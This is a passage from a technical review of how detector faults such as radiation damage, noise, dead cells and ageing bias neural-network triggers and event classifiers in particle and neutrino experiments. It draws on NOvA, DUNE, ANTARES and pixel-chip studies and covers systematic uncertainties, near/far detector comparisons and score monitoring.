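| Damage at 1,100 inverse femtobarns plus noise of 90 electrons | Not reported | Efficiency within 10 points, data reduction within 9 |

Radiation damage is by far the most serious of these faults. It traps some of the charge and changes the shape of the clusters, and a network with its original weights then rejects many high-momentum particles. This failure could be hard to notice because it reduces the chip's data output, as the filter is meant to do. The losses would also compound across layers, since a first-level trigger would need at least two. If each layer independently kept 90% of the clusters, both clusters would be kept for 81% of particles. That share would fall to 36% if each layer kept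 60%, and to 9% if each kept 30%.

Retraining recovers most of the loss, so Shekar and colleagues stress that the chip's weights must be reprogrammable. It is less clear how often operators would have to update them, because no damage levels between zero and 370 inverse femtobarns were simulated. If the efficiency fell steadily by 30 percentage points over that range, it would lose one point about every 12 inverse femtobarns, and operators would have to update the weights about every 60 inverse femtobarns to keep the loss below 5 points.

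The masked-pixel result is reassuring, but the test was mild because a single zeroed pixel changes only one of the 13 sums. Noise in the empty pixels also hardly mattered, because the team trained and tested this network with a threshold of 400 electrons per pixel, five times the simulated noise. The test does not cover a dead column, or a hot pixel before operators mask it.

The noise test with the old weights may have been harsher than necessary. Adding up 21 pixels with independent noise of 100 electrons gives each sum a noise of $100\sqrt{21} = 458$ electrons. The paper mentions no threshold for this test. A threshold would have removed most of that noise with little loss of performance, since raising the threshold to 1,500 electrons and retraining lowered performance by less than 5 points. The test was too gentle in another respect, because a pixel's threshold is wrong by about the same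 amount in every event, but the formula models this error as random noise, whose effect averages out over many events.

Both training and testing used simulation, so the recovery after retraining is a best case. A real chip would need weights trained on an imperfect model of radiation damage. The network also received the true hit position from the simulation, but this matters little because a precision of about a millimetre is enough, and a chip can easily get that from the cluster's coordinates. More worryingly, every simulated particle hit one of the nine central pixels. A real chip would have to locate the cluster and centre the array on it, and a dead or hot pixel could make it choose the wrong centre.

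Operators could measure such losses if the chip occasionally sent out its data unfiltered. Physicists would use the outer layers of the tracker to identify high-momentum particles, then run the chip's network offline on the clusters those particles left. About 900 of these clusters would be enough to measure an efficiency of 90% to within one percentage point.

### An older test of a trigger classifier

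*Topology classification with deep learning to improve real-time event selection* (Nguyen, Weitekamp and colleagues, 2018), an early study of a neural trigger, used a much simpler fault. The collider's proton bunches cross every 25 nanoseconds, but at the time CMS and ATLAS could each record only about 1,000 events per second. The study trained networks to pick out top-quark pairs and W bosons from events that had already passed a loose selection. That selection would have accepted 690 events per second, and the networks cut this to about 270 while keeping 99% of each kind of signal.

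To imitate errors in the simulation, the team changed each particle's momentum by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10% and recalculated quantities such as the missing momentum. The table shows the efficiency for top-quark pairs.

| Background accepted | Efficiency, original events | Efficiency, smeared events |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2% | 99.0% | 97.6% |
| 0.7% | 95.0% | 90.9% |
| 0.2% | 90.0% | 83.5% |

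Nguyen and colleagues emphasise the small loss in the first row, but the loss is nearly five times as large in the last row, so a test at a loose threshold is a poor guide to how a trigger will perform if it has to run at a tight one. They also seem to have reset the threshold for the smeared events to keep the accepted background fixed, which a running trigger would not do.

Errors on background events also matter because they use up recording capacity. The team found that the classifier's output rate rose from about 34 to 48 events per second when the average number of simultaneous proton collisions increased from 20 to 35. Its efficiency for top-quark pairs fell only to 97%. Other triggers might have to discard more events to make room for the extra 14 per second, so the errors could affect a measurement that does not use the classifier.

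### How a wrong efficiency biases a measurement

Offline, the main danger is a wrong efficiency that nobody notices. Suppose 10,000 neutrinos of one kind interact in a detector. The simulation gives the classifier an efficiency of 80%, but because of a detector fault the actual value is 76%. (For comparison, *New constraints on oscillation parameters from νe appearance and νμ disappearance*, a 2018 paper from the NOvA experiment, gives 78.1% for the classification step of its muon-neutrino selection.) Ignoring background, the classifier selects 7,600 events, and the analyst calculates

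$$\hat{N} = \frac{7{,}600}{0.80} = 9{,}500$$

The result is 5% too low. Its statistical standard error is $\sqrt{7{,}600}/0.80 = 109$, so the bias is about 4.6 standard errors. With only 100 interactions, the same 5% bias would be less than half a standard error, so a classifier that was good enough for an experiment's first results may be too inaccurate after ten years of data.

Extra background can mask a drop in efficiency. Suppose the analyst expects 1,000 background events in the selected sample, but the fault raises the number to 1,300. The classifier then selects 8,900 events in total. The analyst subtracts 1,000 and divides by the assumed efficiency of 0.80 to get 9,875 signal events. This is only 1.25% too low, although the efficiency and the background are each wrong by much more.

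### From detector variations to an error bar

Suppose raising the simulated noise level by one standard deviation lowers the efficiency from 80% to 76%. The analyst assigns a 5% systematic uncertainty and reports 9,500 ± 109 (statistical) ± 475 (systematic). The true value of 10,000 now lies about one combined standard error away. The total uncertainty is realistic, but it is 4.5 times the statistical uncertainty. Measuring the noise level and using the correct efficiency would be much better.

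An experiment that fits a whole energy spectrum gives each variation a nuisance parameter, an adjustable number that represents the state of the detector. In simplified form, the fit minimises

$$-\ln \mathcal{L} = \sum_i \left[\lambda_i(\theta) - n_i + n_i \ln\frac{n_i}{\lambda_i(\theta)}\right] + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \theta_k^2$$

where $n_i$ is the number of events recorded in energy bin $i$, $\lambda_i$ is the predicted number, and $\theta_k$ is the size of variation $k$ in standard deviations. Moving one parameter by one standard deviation costs 0.5, so the fit does this only if the data agree better afterwards. The weakness is that a fault missing from the list can still affect the fit. If a dead electronics board removes events at low energy, the fit may shift the noise level or the energy scale to compensate, and the data will then appear to confirm a shift that never happened.

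The score threshold also affects the systematic uncertainty. *Status of a Deep Learning Based Measurement of the Inclusive Muon Neutrino Charged-current Cross Section*, a 2017 paper from NOvA, describes choosing the threshold that minimises the fractional systematic uncertainty. Statistical errors were below 1% in most bins, so the team could accept losing some events. A companion study of pion production, *Progress of the Charged Pion Semi-Inclusive Neutrino Charged Current Cross Section* (2017), found that the efficiency uncertainty was mostly flat but rose at high scores. That study varied the model of neutrino interactions. Detector faults could easily add to the rise, because a high threshold keeps only the events that look most typical.

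### Faults that act together

Varying one fault at a time misses errors that occur only when two faults combine. Suppose a classifier can identify an event from either of two views, and fails only if both are spoiled. Two faults each spoil a different view in 10% of events. Neither fault causes errors alone, so the estimated uncertainty is zero. Together they cause errors in 1% of events if they occur independently, and in up to 10% if they affect the same events, as two dead boards covering the same region might.

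The smartpixels tests include one combination of faults, noise with radiation damage. After retraining, efficiency fell by at most 3 points with noise, 7 points with radiation damage and 10 points with both. Adding 3 and 7 in quadrature, as physicists do for independent uncertainties, gives only 7.6. The comparison is imprecise because these are upper limits from networks retrained for each condition, and the noise levels differed slightly. Still, it suggests that damage and noise degrade the network's performance in the same direction.

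Ten faults have 45 pairs, and simulating each pair separately is slow. A faster approach is to draw all the settings at random at once, many times, and look at the spread of the results. *Systematic Uncertainties and Cross-Checks for the NOvA Joint νμ+νe Analysis* (Gandrajula and Groh, 2018) describes this method for NOvA's interaction model, which has more than 80 uncertainties. The team made the largest uncertainties fit parameters, varied the rest together, and kept the five combinations that caused the most variation, scaled up to cover the full spread. The same method would work for detector faults if the physicist reruns the classifier on every draw.

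### One percent on the score

*A Bayesian approach to the long-baseline neutrino oscillation sensitivity of DUNE* (Abbaslu, Abd Alrahman and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well DUNE will measure neutrino oscillation, the change of flavour as neutrinos travel. A convolutional network sorts the simulated far-detector events, and the team gives each event's score an uncertainty of 1%, which they call ad hoc.

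The effect of this uncertainty depends on how many events lie near the threshold. If $p(c)$ is the density of signal events at a threshold $c$, lowering all the scores by 1% changes the efficiency by about

$$\Delta\epsilon \approx -0.01\, c\, p(c)$$

Suppose 80% of signal events have scores very close to 1, and the other 20% are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then $p(c)$ is 0.2 at a threshold of 0.5, and the efficiency falls by 0.1 percentage points, one-fortieth of the 4-point drop in the earlier example. If the team varied each event's score independently, the effect would be even smaller, because most of the shifts would cancel.

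A 1% score uncertainty may therefore be far too small for a fault such as strong noise, which cut the ICARUS light classifier's efficiency to 66% at a fixed threshold, or too large for a well-calibrated detector. Nobody can tell without running the network on detector variations. The 1% figure is defensible in a study that uses only simulated data, and Abbaslu and colleagues write that realistic systematic effects will matter more once DUNE has real data. In their simulation of the full exposure, the systematic uncertainty on the muon-neutrino samples is already much larger than the statistical uncertainty.

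The study did improve another part of the detector model by allowing variations at the far detector to move events from one energy bin to another. It now relies less on the assumption that each variation multiplies a bin's contents by its own separate factor. But changing a finished score by 1% cannot show how two faults would combine inside the network.

Data from DUNE's near detector, which is close to the source of the beam, cannot yet constrain the errors of the far detector's network. The near detector's reconstruction software was unfinished, so the team selected its events by track length and average energy deposit instead of using a network. Data from that selection can still constrain the beam and the interaction model.

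### How NOvA treats its event classifier

NOvA has used a convolutional event classifier on real data for years. Its 290-tonne near detector is at Fermilab, about 1 km from the neutrino beam's source, and its 14,000-tonne far detector is 810 km away in Minnesota. Both are made of plastic cells filled with liquid scintillator, which gives off light when a charged particle passes through. The experiment measures how many muon neutrinos disappear and how many electron neutrinos appear between the two detectors.

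*A Convolutional Neural Network Neutrino Event Classifier* (2016) reports that in the first tests of the classifier, systematic variations changed the selected signal by 1.9% for muon neutrinos and 1.6% for electron neutrinos, no more than for NOvA's older selections. The muon-neutrino background changed by 20%, but this background was very small. If background made up 2% of the sample, for example, a 20% error in it would change the total by only 0.4%.

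To estimate calibration errors, NOvA physicists deliberately miscalibrate the simulation before reconstruction. According to Gandrajula and Groh, one version shifts the energy scale of every cell, and another applies a shift that varies along each cell's length. The software then reconstructs and classifies the events again, so the variations include how the miscalibrated image changes the network's output. This is sounder than adding an uncertainty to the final score.

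Mulder (2022), in *Adversarial training to improve robustness of deep neutrino classifiers*, examined the network separately and found that the uncertainties in NOvA's measurements, including calibration and light level, had a negligible effect on its performance. Even replacing the program that simulates neutrino interactions made little difference. Mulder also tried domain adaptation, but it helped little because the differences it could remove were so small. These results do not extend to dead or noisy cells, since calibration and light-level errors change an image's brightness far more than its pattern.

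NOvA reduces the remaining uncertainty by comparing its two detectors. In simplified form, it predicts the number of far-detector events in each energy bin as

$$F_{\text{predicted}} = F_{\text{simulated}} \times \frac{N_{\text{data}}}{N_{\text{simulated}}}$$

where $N$ is the number of near-detector events. An error common to both detectors cancels, but an error in only one does not. In the invented example below, the simulation predicts 1,000 far-detector events, and a fault lowers the classifier's efficiency by 5% of its value.

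| Where the fault is | Near-detector data ÷ simulation | Predicted far events | Recorded far events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 0.95 | 950 | 950 |
| Far detector only | 1.00 | 1,000 | 950 |
| Near detector only | 0.95 | 950 | 1,000 |

In the last case, the measurement is wrong even though the far detector works perfectly. With real uncertainties, comparing the two detectors cut the total systematic uncertainty on the number of selected electron-neutrino signal events from 15.9% to 7.9%. Most of this reduction came from smaller uncertainties about the beam and the neutrino interactions. The calibration uncertainty increased because the team varied the two detectors' calibrations separately.

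The comparison can also remove a discrepancy without explaining it. According to *Three-flavour oscillations with accelerator neutrino beams* (2020), a review, NOvA used it to correct differences of 4–13% between data and simulation for muon neutrinos. Such a difference could come from the beam, the interaction model or the classifier. If a classifier error in the near detector contributes to it, the correction carries that error to the far detector.

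One such error came from the step before classification. In *Improved measurement of neutrino oscillation parameters by the NOvA experiment*, Acero, Adamson and colleagues (2021) explain that the near detector records many neutrino interactions at nearly the same time, and the software sometimes assigned hits to the wrong one. As a result, the selection efficiency differed between data and simulation. A new clustering method reduced the difference to less than 1%. Retraining the classifier might have reduced the symptoms, but the team fixed the cause. (NOvA has since published a measurement based on ten years of data, by Abubakar, Acero and colleagues (2025), *Precision measurement of neutrino oscillation parameters with 10 years of data*.)

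### Testing the classifier on hybrid events

A control sample is a set of real events whose class physicists know from other information. Such samples are hard to find for electron neutrinos because the beam contains few of these neutrinos before oscillation. NOvA physicists therefore build the samples from the plentiful muon-neutrino events in the near detector.

The software finds the muon track and deletes its hits. Close to the interaction point, where the muon overlaps with other particles, the software subtracts only the energy that a muon would typically leave. It then simulates an electron with the same starting point, direction and energy as the muon, adds the electron's hits to the rest of the event, and reruns the reconstruction. The team does this to both real and simulated muon-neutrino events and compares how often the classifier selects them as electron neutrinos. Gandrajula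 and Groh report that the selection efficiencies for real and simulated events agreed at the 2% level, for both neutrinos and antineutrinos.

This test can reveal errors in the simulation of the other particles from the interaction, and the effect of real noise or dead cells on them. It cannot reveal an error in the simulated electron, because the same simulation supplies the electron in both samples. It also covers only the near detector, so it would miss a fault in the far detector.

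Cosmic rays fill part of this gap. About 148,000 cosmic-ray muons cross the far detector every second, and some radiate a photon that starts an electromagnetic shower, much like an electron's. The software removes the muon and keeps the shower. These showers are real, so they can expose a wrong energy scale or a badly simulated shower shape, as well as dead cells in the far detector. But they have no interaction point with other particles around it, and cosmic-ray muons mostly travel downwards, whereas the beam is nearly horizontal. For instance, both tests could miss an error that occurs only when a horizontal shower overlaps a proton track.

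### Following the detector over time

A simulation with fixed settings becomes less accurate as a detector ages. The light recorded in NOvA's cells falls by about 0.3% per year, or nearly 2% over the six years of data that Acero and colleagues analysed, so they calibrated shorter periods separately.

ANTARES was a neutrino telescope that operated on the Mediterranean seabed until 2022. Its physicists simulated each data-taking run, usually a few hours long, using the telescope's settings and conditions during that run. Run-dependent simulation can reproduce any fault the experiment has recorded, such as a light sensor that was switched off for a week. It cannot include a fault that nobody has noticed, but it makes such a fault easier to find. The simulation already accounts for known changes, so they cannot explain a remaining difference between it and the data.

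Albert, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Framework for Enhanced Neutrino Reconstruction of Single-line Events*, used these simulations to test how changes over time affect a network that reconstructs track directions. They divided simulated events from 2007 to 2017 into five periods, trained the network on three, validated it on a fourth and tested it on the fifth. They did not report this test for their classifier, which separates tracks from showers with about 80% accuracy.

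The average angular error was 26.3 degrees for the earliest period and 30.0 degrees for the latest. When the team split the same events at random, the average error was between 28.1 and 28.4 degrees. Albert and colleagues attribute the differences between periods to ageing and to sensors and whole detector lines that were not always working.

The error may be larger for later events because they contain less information, with fewer sensors working, or because the network had no examples of late conditions. The test cannot separate these causes. To do so, one could calculate the error of the network trained on randomly divided events for the latest period alone. If that error is also about 30 degrees, retraining on recent events will not help. The test on the latest period gave the worst result, and it is the only one that resembles a running experiment, which always applies a network trained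 on past data to new data.

This test used only simulated events, so it could not reveal a fault that the simulation leaves out. Albert and colleagues therefore compared the directions reconstructed from real data with those from the matching simulated runs. The distributions were similar, especially after keeping only events with a small estimated error. This cut removes much of the background noise but could also remove the events that a fault has damaged most. A fuller comparison would check whether the cut keeps the same share of real and simulated events.

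### Monitoring the scores

The simplest check during running is to monitor the distribution of the classifier's scores. This needs no labels and works for both triggers and offline classifiers. NOvA has compared near-detector scores with simulation since its early analyses, as *Recent Results of Electron-Neutrino Appearance Measurement at NOvA* (2016) describes. Comparing scores from new and older data from the same detector would also work, and would not depend on the simulation.

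The number of events limits how small a change this check can detect. Suppose 10% of events are signal, and the classifier selects 80% of the signal and 1% of the background, or 8.9% of all events. If a fault lowers the signal efficiency to 76%, the selected fraction falls to 8.5%, and detecting the change at three standard errors takes about 46,000 events. A near detector can collect that many, but a far detector that records only hundreds of beam neutrinos cannot. Physicists at the far detector would have to monitor the classifier's scores for cosmic rays instead, which would reveal a noisy region but perhaps not a problem specific to neutrinos.

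Monitoring works best for faults that shift many scores in the same direction, such as a loss of gain or a general rise in noise. A change in the beam can also shift the scores, so an alarm may not mean that the detector is at fault. A fault can also leave the score distribution stable if background events with similar scores replace lost signal events. Physicists could detect such a fault by also plotting where in the detector the selected events occur, since a dead or noisy board would leave a hole or a cluster in that map.
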